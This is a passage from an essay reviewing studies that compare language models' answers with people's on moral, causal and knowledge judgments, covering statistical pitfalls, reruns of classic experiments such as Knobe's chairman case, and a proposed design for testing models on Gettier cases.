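Effect size at least measures how strong the reaction is. The usual version, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation, so it can grow because the difference is larger or because the spread is smaller. In the worked example, it is 5.6 times as large for the model as for people, with a factor of 1.5 coming from the larger difference and a factor of 3.75 from the smaller spread. Cui and colleagues separated the two in their data. GPT-4's differences between conditions were 147% larger than people's, and its standard deviations were 45% smaller. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 271% and 52%. Both models therefore overreacted to the changed features, as well as varying less than people.

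All of these measures can miss how answers are spread out. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 7, while a model always answers 4, the means are identical but nobody agrees with the model. The Wasserstein distance captures this difference by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, which here is three points. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports a somewhat similar case, in which people rated how moral it would be to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. Of these people, 29.7% chose 1, the lowest rating, and 33% chose 5 or higher. ChatGPT answered 2 every time, an instance of the "correct answer" effect.

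The distance between models' answers and people's has to be compared with a baseline, because two samples of people also differ. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had models simulate 85 people's answers to two questionnaires and estimated the baseline by repeatedly resampling the human answers. Pairs of human samples differed by 0.03 of the scale's length on one questionnaire and 0.02 on the other. The models' answers differed from people's by an average of 0.19 and 0.07, respectively.

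For yes/no questions, the Wasserstein distance is the gap between the proportions answering yes. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used this gap to compare ten models with Reddit users on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The GPT models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, were off by 0.25 on average. The gap was small where people agreed and rose to about 0.34 where they were almost evenly split. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's answer is off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by nearly 0.5 when they are almost evenly split. The trend therefore doesn't show that models judge difficult cases worse, since a model whose answers vary too little would also produce it.

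A model can be close to people's answers in every condition and still miss an effect. If 60% of people say yes in one condition and 40% in the other, a model that says yes half the time in both is only ten percentage points off in each condition but shows no effect. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a model's errors do the most damage when they are correlated with the feature under study. In the worked example, errors of −1, −1, +1 and +1 average zero but inflate the difference between the extreme conditions by half.

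### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

Results from repeated runs of one model generalise only to further runs of that model with the same prompt and settings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that the runs may be independent draws from the model's distribution of answers, but counting them as separate participants overstates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

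A significance test on such runs is valid only for testing whether this model, with these settings and this exact wording, would give the same average answer in both conditions over unlimited runs. A low p-value is evidence that it wouldn't, but the difference may still be too small to matter. If changing a word shifts the average rating by a tenth of a point, reaching significance would take about 1,730 participants per condition with the spread of the people in the worked example, but 123 runs with the model's spread, and a researcher can get more runs in minutes.

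Counting reruns of the same questions as new evidence can be even worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on comparing models' accuracy, considers the extreme case in which temperature is zero and every rerun gives the same result. The reruns add no information, but a researcher who counts each one as a new observation can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

A result can also depend on which wordings the researcher chose. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates this with an old thought experiment about whether people do better on nouns or verbs. One experimenter picks a list of each, tests plenty of participants and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another uses different lists and finds that verbs are significantly easier. Both tested enough people, but each used only one set of words. Likewise, running the chairman story a thousand times shows only how a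 model responds to that story. To learn whether the model generally treats harmful side effects as intentional, a researcher needs many stories. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than on the number of answers. Adding models helps less than one might expect because, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, different models are not independent of one another either.

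More runs also can't correct a model's bias. In the first condition of the worked example, people average 2 and the model averages 1, and extra runs only make the estimate of the model's average more precise. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to choose the number of simulated answers so that the resulting interval reflects the model's mismatch with people. For yes/no questions, that number also measures how many human respondents the model can stand in for. As a rough illustration, if people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the model's one-point error is about what you would expect from averaging two people's answers.

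### What personas are meant to add

A persona is a description of a respondent included in the prompt, such as "a 49-year-old woman who is not a student". Researchers vary the persona from run to run, hoping to reproduce the differences between people that are missing when they repeat the same prompt.

Brief demographic personas have had little effect. Wu and Dreher gave each run an age, gender and student status that matched their human samples. A difference of almost 16 years in the persona's age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points, and typically by less than 0.10. Russo and colleagues found that models with personas were no closer to people than the plain GPT models. Pooling different models' answers worked better, reducing the average gap to 0.22.

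Language models given detailed personas can approximate a group's average views. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) built personas from the backgrounds and beliefs of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science who had taken a survey on whether science describes reality. The simulated population's average views were within a few percent of the real population's, but the simulated respondents held more coherent views than the people did.

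Giving a model a persona also changes the question it is answering. A model told to answer as a pensioner from Ohio is predicting what someone else would say. A market researcher may want that, but researchers testing whether the model grasps the concept of knowledge should ask it, without a persona, whether the character in the story knows.

### Refusals and unusable answers

When a model refuses to answer or replies in the wrong format, researchers must decide how to handle that run. Suppose a model is asked 100 times whether pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma is permissible. It says "permissible" 10 times, says "impermissible" 20 times and refuses 70 times. If the researchers drop the refusals, the model approves of pushing him in 33% of its answers. If they count refusals as disapproval, the figure is 10%. If the model would have said "permissible" every time it refused, the figure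 would be 80%. The problem is worse when refusals are more common in one condition than in another, because dropping them can then create or erase a difference between the two.

Researchers usually drop refusals and invalid answers. Machidon and colleagues calculated agreement only over valid answers. Cummins removed a simulated participant if any of its answers was a refusal or nonsense, and left out any set-up that gave complete data for fewer than half of the participants. Other researchers drop whole models. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, left out Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and Cui and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Large, which sometimes answered only five or six of 20 questions. The published scores therefore describe only models that give usable answers, and only the cases in which they do. Cui and colleagues also adapted the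 prompts for 35.3% of their studies, in some cases because a model had overlooked the feature that the experiment varied. They report that replication rates were about the same for studies with and without adapted prompts.

Cui and colleagues also excluded the few cases, under 3%, in which a model gave the same answer on every run, because some of the statistics can't be calculated when the answers don't vary. The exclusion is understandable, but it removes the cases where models are least like a human sample.

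### Opposite headlines from similar results

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants*, reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings, which they called striking. Two years later, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues stated in the title of a paper that ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments, although, as Wu and Dreher recount, they too found an almost perfect correlation. They objected that the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

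Correlation across scenarios and differences between matched conditions are both defensible measures of agreement, but they answer different questions. When scenarios range from kindness to cruelty, a model can fairly easily achieve a high correlation with people's ratings, because it only needs to put the scenarios in roughly the right order. Comparing closely matched conditions is a more informative test of a concept. If the conditions differ only in whether a belief is true by luck, researchers can compare how much that difference shifts the model's answers and people's answers, in raw points or percentages.

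A single study can find both agreement and disagreement between models and people. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that matter in law, such as how many days someone may reasonably take to accept a contract. They asked each model every question 20 times. The models' distributions of answers were statistically distinguishable from people's, but often lay within the range of people's answers. Human answers to such vague questions vary enormously, so falling within their range is fairly weak evidence of agreement.

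The choice of set-up can also determine the result. Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and way of presenting the questions. Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The most accurate set-up, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18. Set-ups that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so a researcher who tries several and reports only one could make the same model look similar to people or very different from them.

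## Published experiments rerun on models

Knobe's figures for the chairman (82% called the harm intentional, 23% the help) came from 78 people in a Manhattan park. Knobe then asked 42 more people about a lieutenant and his soldiers instead of a chairman and the environment, and got 77% and 30%. Many Labs 2, a multinational project that repeated 28 psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry in about 8,000 people. A model that has learned the folk concept of intentional action should show this asymmetry too, though this is an easy test because so much has been written about the chairman.

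### GPT-3.5 and the last option on the list

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) reran 14 of those 28 experiments on GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003), about 1,000 times each at the default temperature. For the chairman story, they analysed a seven-point question about blame or praise, not the question about intention. GPT-3.5 gave the chairman "a lot of blame" in all 520 runs about the harm and "a lot of praise" in 99.2% of the 520 runs about the help, even though he had said he didn't care about the benefit. In Many Labs 2, about half of the people chose the highest degree of blame, and hardly any chose the highest degree of praise.

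Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the options. In the harm case, 94% of runs still gave the chairman a lot of blame, but in the help case, 96.3% now gave him no praise. "A lot of praise" had come last on the original list and "no praise" came last on the reversed one, so the model was apparently choosing the last option when asked about praise. A researcher who used only the reversed list could have reported a strong, humanlike asymmetry between blame and praise.

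In six of the 14 experiments, GPT-3.5 answered an important question the same way on nearly every run, so Park and colleagues could not calculate the statistics they had planned. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions about politics, money and morality about as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. They used the label when at least 99% of runs agreed. When the options were listed in reverse order, six of nine such answers were still given in at least 90% of runs. The model's answer about its politics changed, however. It described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order and as strongly liberal in 99.3% with the reversed order.

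Uniform answers are therefore weak evidence of a settled view, unless they persist after a change like this. The researchers couldn't tell whether the uniformity came from the training text, fine-tuning or changes that OpenAI makes to a model's inputs and outputs. In the eight experiments they could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings, while Many Labs 2 had reproduced four.

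### The chairman again, with four chat models

Almeida and colleagues reran eight experiments on moral and legal judgment on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. These models have long had successors, so the results are historical, but the study still illustrates well how much findings can differ from one concept to the next.

This time the models answered the question about intention. Across all runs, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro said every time that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and never said that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2's answers also shifted between the harm and help cases, but much less.

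The gap was 59 percentage points in people (82% against 23%) and 100 points in three models. Morality could influence the models' concept of intention more strongly than it influences ours. But the gap would also be 100 points if a model were exactly as likely as people to answer "intentional" in each case and always gave its more likely answer, because 82% would become 100% and 23% would become 0%. Answers to a yes/no question aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

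On scales from 0 to 6, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave the chairman more blame and more praise than people did. Claude 2.1's ratings differed less between the harm and help cases than people's did, and it rated the praise he deserved at 3 in every run. The standard deviation, averaged over the four models, was 0.30 for blame and 0.77 for praise, compared with 1.32 and 1.41 for people. Gemini Pro's praise ratings, however, varied more than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.65.

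The largest effect size in these ratings was about 11 standard deviations. If the ratings had varied as much as people's, even the largest possible difference, six points, would have been only 4.4 standard deviations.

### When a lie is forbidden, allowed or required

For the deception experiment, the team used three stories by one of its members, Neele Engelmann. Each story has three versions, in which deceiving someone should seem forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In the first two versions of one story, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that he has been killed. In the forbidden version, she would want the truth, and the doctor would deceive her only because he is too busy to comfort an upset patient. In the permissible version, she has less than an hour to live, and he wants her to die peacefully. In the obligatory version, a woman is recovering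 from a heart attack and any shock would kill her, so her sister wants to hide the news that the woman's son has broken his leg.

Almeida and colleagues scored "forbidden" as 0, "permissible" as 1 and "obligatory" as 2, and averaged the answers for each of the nine texts. The averages correlated with people's at 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for Gemini Pro. The Gemini Pro correlation is very uncertain because it rests on only nine points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.96), and a third of that model's answers were unusable.

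For the six texts in which deception should seem forbidden or permissible, GPT-4 gave the expected verdict on every run, while 10% to 40% of people gave a different one. For the other three texts, most people chose "obligatory", but GPT-4 chose it less often than they did. This doesn't fit the idea that the model just repeats the majority's answer. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had steered GPT-4 away from endorsing lies, though they had no data to check this. Gemini Pro also called deception obligatory less often than people did, but in some cases it more often permitted deception that people clearly thought forbidden.

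### Who set off the motion detector?

The causation experiment produced the most interesting disagreement. In one of its stories, by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), a boss tells Suzy to be in a room at exactly 9am and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up, which sets off a motion detector that responds only to more than one person. People agree more strongly that Billy caused the detector to go off than they do in a version where he was allowed to come, although his physical contribution is the same in both.

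When one person is enough to trigger the detector, people agree *less* strongly that Billy caused it to go off if he broke the rule than if he didn't.

Icard and colleagues explain this reversal by proposing that when someone breaks a rule, we tend to imagine what would have happened if he had kept it. If the detector needs two people, it would have stayed silent without Billy, so he looks like the cause. If it needs only one, Suzy would have set it off anyway, so he looks less like the cause. Their experiment used four stories with both set-ups, and Almeida and colleagues gave all of them to the models. The table shows how breaking the rule changed agreement that the rule-breaker was the cause.

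| Respondent | Both people needed | One person enough |
|---|---|---|
| People | Raised it | Lowered it |
| GPT-4 | Raised it | Raised it, by 1.2 standard deviations |
| Gemini Pro | Raised it | Raised it, by 0.71 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raised it, but perhaps by chance | Lowered it by 0.48, but perhaps by chance |
| Llama 2 | Raised it | Lowered it by 0.33, but perhaps by chance |

When both people's actions were needed for the outcome, all four models rated Billy as more of a cause if he broke a rule. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also did so when Suzy's action alone would have been enough, whereas people rate him as less of a cause in that case. These two models' causal judgments may depend more on moral ones than people's do, or they may be less sensitive to how the two actions combine. A lack of variety in the models' answers can't explain the difference, because it wouldn't reverse the direction of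 the effect.

The experiment has 16 conditions, so 100 runs give only about six per condition. I would not put much trust in any single number here.

The correlations between models and people across the 16 conditions are also misleading on their own. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, 0.68, even though it reversed one of the two effects found in people. Claude 2.1 showed both effects in the same direction as people, but its correlation was −0.01.

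### The other five experiments

On a questionnaire about moral values, all four models gave loyalty less weight than people did. The models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's do. When a risky act turned out badly, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 judged the risk and the agent more harshly by 1.4 to 6 standard deviations, whereas the largest effect in people was 0.83. Most of these effects shrink in people who see the good and bad outcomes side by side. The same comparison removed the effects in GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, left them large in Claude 2.1 and made most of them larger in Llama 2. People rated a capable adult's consent as no less valid when the adult had failed to think it through, but the three models with enough usable answers all rated it as less valid.

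The correlations between each model's average answers and people's vary enormously between experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.96 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Moral values | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Rule-breaking | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Bad luck, one outcome shown | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Bad luck, both outcomes shown | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
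| Consent | 0.58 | – | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Causation | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Almeida and colleagues recommend assessing models one concept at a time, because results on a single concept can give a misleading picture of a model overall. For example, GPT-4's responses were almost human on deception, while Gemini Pro's were far from human on consent.

### Humanlike, or a psychology of their own

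The team wanted to decide between two hypotheses. The first is that models answer much as ordinary people do, which would make sense for systems that learned from human writing and feedback. If so, effects found in people should appear in models at roughly the same size. The second is that models get from a story to a verdict differently than people do, so theories of human judgment won't explain their answers. In that case, models might all differ from people in the same way, or each in its own way.

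The exaggerated effects count against the first hypothesis as stated, because it predicts effects of similar size. But they are consistent with a weaker version, that models may learn which way most people lean but not how much people disagree. This would explain the chairman case and much of the deception experiment.

That explanation would not account for causation or consent, where models moved in a different direction from people. The results also don't support the idea that models share a single psychology, since GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 diverged when one person was enough to trigger the detector. The models did agree with each other on consent, and they came closer than the public to what Almeida and colleagues describe as the received view in philosophy, law and medical ethics, that consent is valid only if it is autonomous. The team mentions that models may resemble experts more than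 ordinary people, but didn't test this.

Almeida and colleagues suspect that something in the models' shared architecture causes the exaggeration. But all four of their models had also been fine-tuned on human feedback, and *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the Knobe effect was weak in base models and grew with fine-tuning.

Memorisation could also explain the chairman results, since Knobe's paper is old and very widely cited. It explains the deception results less well, because Engelmann's study was still a manuscript when the team ran its tests, and GPT-4's answers to it were just as uniform and about as close to people's.

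### Which features carry the weight

Each of these reruns varies one or two features, but *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many at once, using 206 stories from 24 papers. In 144 of them, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it is whether an act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. Two experts marked the factors in each story, such as whether an event was abnormal, the agent knew what would happen, or a harm was avoidable.

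The researchers first sorted the stories by whether people mostly said yes, mostly said no, or were within ten percentage points of an even split ("ambiguous"), and checked whether models fell into the same category. GPT-4 did best, but it matched people on only 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 47% on the moral stories, because 29 of the 62 were in that category.

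They then estimated each factor's weight. Suppose people say "permissible" 70% of the time in stories where the victim would have died anyway, and 50% of the time where the death was avoidable. The factor's weight is the difference, 20 percentage points. The same calculation using a model's probability of answering yes shows whether the factor has a similar weight in the model's answers.

The weights often differed, and in ways that the overall agreement scores conceal:

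- People were about 25 points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) reacted even more strongly, while some smaller models showed no such tendency.
- People tend to pick out events that break a rule made by humans, such as a ban on running in the hallway, over events that are merely unusual. GPT-4 and Claude v1 did the same, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the reverse.
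- Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's greater reluctance to accept harm caused with personal force.
- No model clearly shared people's greater readiness to accept harm as a side effect than as a means.
- People were more accepting of an act that also saved the agent's own life. ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned towards acts that benefit others, which may be what we would want from a machine with no life to save.

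These weights are less precise than they look, because subtracting one average from another isolates a factor only if everything else balances out, as it does when researchers combine features at random. The moral stories came from only four papers, and those involving personal force may differ from the rest in other ways.

Still, misreading the stories doesn't seem to explain the differences, at least in the larger models. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain answers that disagreed with people's, and checked 20 explanations from each. GPT-4 never got the facts of a story wrong, whereas the small model text-curie-001 did so 11 times. After seeing a few examples, another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, labelled causal factors with 85.5% accuracy and moral factors with 70.9%. A model can apparently recognise a factor without giving it the weight that people do. The explanations for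 the moral stories gave the researchers the impression that the larger models applied a fixed principle, usually against intervening, whereas people took more of the circumstances into account.

### What has changed in newer models

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still showed low variance and very large effects. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) gave it and three small open models the same 14 experiments that Park and colleagues used. Among the human participants in Many Labs 2, the difference between the two conditions of the chairman experiment was 1.75 standard deviations. At a temperature of 1, it was 10.4 for GPT-4o, 3.0 for Mistral 7B, 1.7 for Qwen 2 7B and 0.7 for Llama 3 8B. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature to 0.5 raised the difference to 21.6, which on a seven-point scale requires a standard deviation below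 0.3.

Qwen 2 7B's result here almost exactly matches the human one, but probably nobody would conclude that it understands intentional action better than GPT-4o does. The difference and spread in its answers at that temperature happen to combine to produce the match.

A large effect in a model can also reverse a human tendency instead of magnifying it. In an experiment about gifts, people judge an expensive scarf more generous than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. GPT-3.5 showed the same effect, at 9.25 standard deviations compared with 0.78 in people. GPT-4o showed the opposite effect, at 8.7 standard deviations with a temperature of 1 and 12.7 with a temperature of 0.5.

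Raising the sampling temperature is a poor remedy. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen and Mistral produced so many invalid answers that Saynova and colleagues could use only five of the 14 experiments for each model.

Richer personas seem to make models' answers more varied. Wong and Maier report pilot results in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* in which personas with psychological traits as well as demographic details made the variance of models' answers 2.4 times as large. This increases the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.5, which would reduce a standardized effect of 10 only to about 6.5 if the averages didn't change. The share of experiments in which models agreed with Many Labs 2 on both the direction of an effect and whether it was significant rose from 7.7% to 37.5%.

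The most recent evidence comes from *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which reran 12 classic studies, including Knobe's, on ten models. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of the ten are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones, although size did not predict success within this group.

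Liu and colleagues scored two things separately. The first is whether a model's data and people's data support the same conclusion about an effect. They convert each set of data into a probability that the effect exists, call these *h* for humans and *a* for the model, and calculate

*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*),

which is the probability that both point the same way. If the human evidence is nearly conclusive (*h* = 0.99) and the model's is weak (*a* = 0.2), the score is about 0.21. They also adjust it so that an effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero. Perfect agreement would score close to 1. The models averaged 0.40, and the best result, from Gemini 3 Flash with demographic personas, was 0.53. The group of social-psychology studies that includes Knobe's did somewhat better than average, at 0.46.

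The second score compares effect sizes. A model scores lower if it gets their relative order wrong or makes them all too large or too small. Because of chance variation, even a perfect imitation of people would score only about 0.93. The best result was 0.27, from Claude Haiku 4.5 when instructed to answer as a human participant.

This low score arose because the effects that were strong in Claude Haiku 4.5 were mostly not the ones that were strong in people. The model produced some effects far too strongly and others hardly at all, and the other models had the same problem. Its effects were roughly the right size overall, and on average somewhat weaker than people's, so the cause was not the general exaggeration that Almeida and colleagues' results would suggest. Models still exaggerate effects in particular experiments, but this no longer describes how they differ from people across a whole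 set of experiments.

Evidence about the spread of answers in these newest models is less direct. Liu and colleagues think the models give the answer they predict a typical participant would give, and so miss the variety of a real population. Changing the temperature of Gemma 4 26B made no consistent difference to its scores. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model made agreement with people worse, although Russo and colleagues had found that pooling models brought them closer to people on everyday dilemmas. Pooling can bring the overall split of answers closer to the human one while blurring the differences between conditions, which are what an experiment measures.

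The models recognised most of the 12 studies but still failed to reproduce many of the results, so familiarity with an experiment is evidently not enough to answer as its participants did. Rewording the tasks and removing identifying details changed the agreement score by at most 5.2 percentage points.

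## Tests of the concept of knowledge

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a language model's answers with people's on Gettier cases, such as the stolen Buick and the stopped clock, or on fake-barn cases, such as the one real house among façades. This is a little surprising, since the stories are short, published human answers exist for many countries, and running the tests would cost almost nothing.

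Researchers have studied models' moral judgment far more than their concept of knowledge. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence. The experiments that Almeida and colleagues reran and the stories in *MoCa* concern morality, law and causation, not knowledge.

A few studies come close to testing models' concept of knowledge. Shurakov's doctoral thesis, *Experimental Contribution to Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy* (2025), reports experiments on people's claims to knowledge and a separate experiment on GPT-4. People were more likely to retract a claim to know something once they realised that a lot was at stake. GPT-4 judged only whether misleading statements were lies and whether they were false. Its judgments in six languages correlated strongly with people's, though it called the statements lies more often, and false less often, than people did.

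*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* treats models' answers to thought experiments as intuitions, but the thought experiments are about free will. The models understood stories about deterministic worlds better than human participants did, yet their answers shifted with the framing and order of the questions. An older study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), gave people and GPT-3 a written false-belief task, which tests whether a reader can work out what a character believes. In a Gettier case, the reader can easily tell what the character believes, already knows that the belief is true, and has to decide whether it amounts to knowledge.

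### Four versions of one story

A sound test would begin with a new story in four matched versions. Suppose Priya wants to know whether the kiln in a pottery studio is on. A lamp on the door should light up only when the kiln is on. A week ago the lamp developed a fault that kept it lit all the time, but Priya never heard about this. In every version, she concludes that the kiln is on.

1. Ordinary knowledge: an electrician has repaired the lamp. The kiln is on, and Priya sees the lit lamp.
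2. Gettier case: nobody has repaired the lamp. The kiln happens to be on, and Priya sees the lit lamp.
3. Justified false belief: nobody has repaired the lamp. The kiln is off, and Priya sees the lit lamp.
4. Unjustified true belief: an electrician has repaired the lamp and the kiln is on, but Priya doesn't look at the lamp. She goes by her horoscope, which promised warmth.

The question in each version is whether Priya knows that the kiln is on. The ordinary-knowledge and Gettier versions differ only in the repair, so the difference between the answers to them measures the effect of luck. Turning the kiln off measures the effect of truth, and replacing the lamp with the horoscope measures the effect of justification. All four versions mention the fault because merely mentioning a possible error makes people less willing to say that someone knows something.

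The cases of false and unjustified belief detect cruder concepts of knowledge. A model that applies "know" to any confident belief will attribute knowledge to Priya even when the kiln is off, and one that counts every true belief as knowledge will include the belief based on the horoscope. Starmans and Friedman (2012) also varied truth, justification and luck in their experiments on people.

The table shows which answers would fit each of three explanations of a model's behaviour. It has one extra row for a decoy, a story that resembles a famous Gettier case but without the luck.

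| Story | Concept of knowledge as justified true belief | Concept that excludes luck | Recall of textbook philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary knowledge | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Gettier case | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Justified false belief | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Unjustified true belief | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Decoy | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |

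Without the decoy, a model that grasps the role of luck would answer exactly like one that recognises a Gettier case and repeats the usual verdict. Wanda's station clock would make a good decoy. Let it stop two days ago, as in the original, but let the station staff restart it and set it correctly this morning. Wanda now knows the time when she looks at it. A model that says she doesn't may be reacting to the words "stopped clock" and a chapter of epistemology. (Other concepts would fit the same answers, as they would for any finite set of cases.)

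People's answers won't fit any column neatly. Among Nagel and colleagues' Canadian students, luck lowered initial attributions of knowledge by only 27 percentage points. A model that always attributes knowledge in ordinary cases and never in Gettier cases would show an effect of 100 points. Its answers would agree with those of most epistemologists but match the students' poorly.

The experimenter therefore needs human answers to the new stories. The experimenter also needs many stories because, as Hall and colleagues suspect, people's judgments may depend partly on things unrelated to knowledge, such as what the character is like. It would also help to ask the model afterwards whether the lamp was working, since we can't learn anything about its concept of knowledge from its answer if it has lost track of the lamp. An expert definition can't replace the human answers, because a survey of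 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists found no agreement on how to define knowledge.

### Why the famous cases are poor test items

Philosophers have discussed Gettier's examples in print since 1963, and they usually give the verdict along with the story. A model trained on that literature has processed the two together many times. LLMpedia's *Gettier problem*, an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up, shows that even a small model can readily describe the topic from its training.

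If a model answers that Smith doesn't know about the ten coins, it may be responding to the fact that Smith is right by luck, or it may be completing a familiar passage. The original stories can't distinguish these explanations, so a test needs items for which the two predict different answers.

Philosophers' judgments about fake-barn cases are less stable than their judgments about Gettier's own cases, as *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) notes, so a model has no single verdict to recall from the literature. A model that gives inconsistent answers about these cases might have a weak grasp of luck, or it might have learned the disagreement among philosophers.

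Cases such as the burglars' pen, where the public's answer differs from the one in the literature, can still show which of the two answers a model gives, but not how the model reached it.

### Knowledge, belief and fact in KaBLE

Researchers have tested simpler parts of the concept more thoroughly. Knowledge, unlike belief, implies truth, so a competent speaker can say that Mary believes something false but not that she knows it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a dataset built around such distinctions. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, based on 1,000 short statements, half true and half false. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true, sometimes after a phrase such as "I know that". Others ask whether the user or a third person believes it, or describe one person's knowledge of what another knows, as in "James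 knows that Mary knows".

The latest version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, all of which now have successors. The table gives the averages from the press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), where "newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

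| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's own belief is false | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The release gives the drops as percentages, but they are probably percentage points. In the 2024 version, which covered 15 models, accuracy was 92.1% when the user's own belief was true and 54.4% when it was false.

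James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the figure is a myth instead of answering 10%. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to, and says that reasoning models had the problem too.

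The third-person results make it hard to conclude that newer models don't understand false belief. If they could not separate what someone believes from what is true, they should fail with Mary's false beliefs as well as the user's, but they lose only 1.6 points on Mary's.

KaBLE is also less informative about knowledge than its name suggests. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* (2025), thinks the results show limits in how models link knowledge to truth. Models check statements accurately after "I know", but less accurately without a phrase that implies truth. But when a false statement follows "I know that", the verb implies that the statement is true, while the model's information implies that it is false. A sensible person could go by either, depending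 on whether they trust the speaker. The tasks also vary whether a claim is true and who holds it, but not why they hold it, so a model that treats knowledge as justified true belief could get every question right.

### A missing concept or a habit of correcting people

Models may fail on questions about users' own false beliefs because developers want their assistants to correct misinformation. A model that does this by default may answer "Is X true?" when the user has asked "Do I believe X?"

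Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used the KaBLE task in which a user states a belief and asks "Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The correct answer is always yes. They then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. With "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims was as follows:

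- 48.3% with no added instruction
- 37.2% when the model had to check the facts
- 56.8% when it could choose
- 80.7% when it was not to check them.

All three instructions mention the user's stated belief, so a reminder of the topic can't explain the whole gain. One sentence is unlikely to have taught the models what a false belief is, so they evidently had much of the ability already and were answering the wrong question.

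The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for "believe", with "Yes" as the first option:

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
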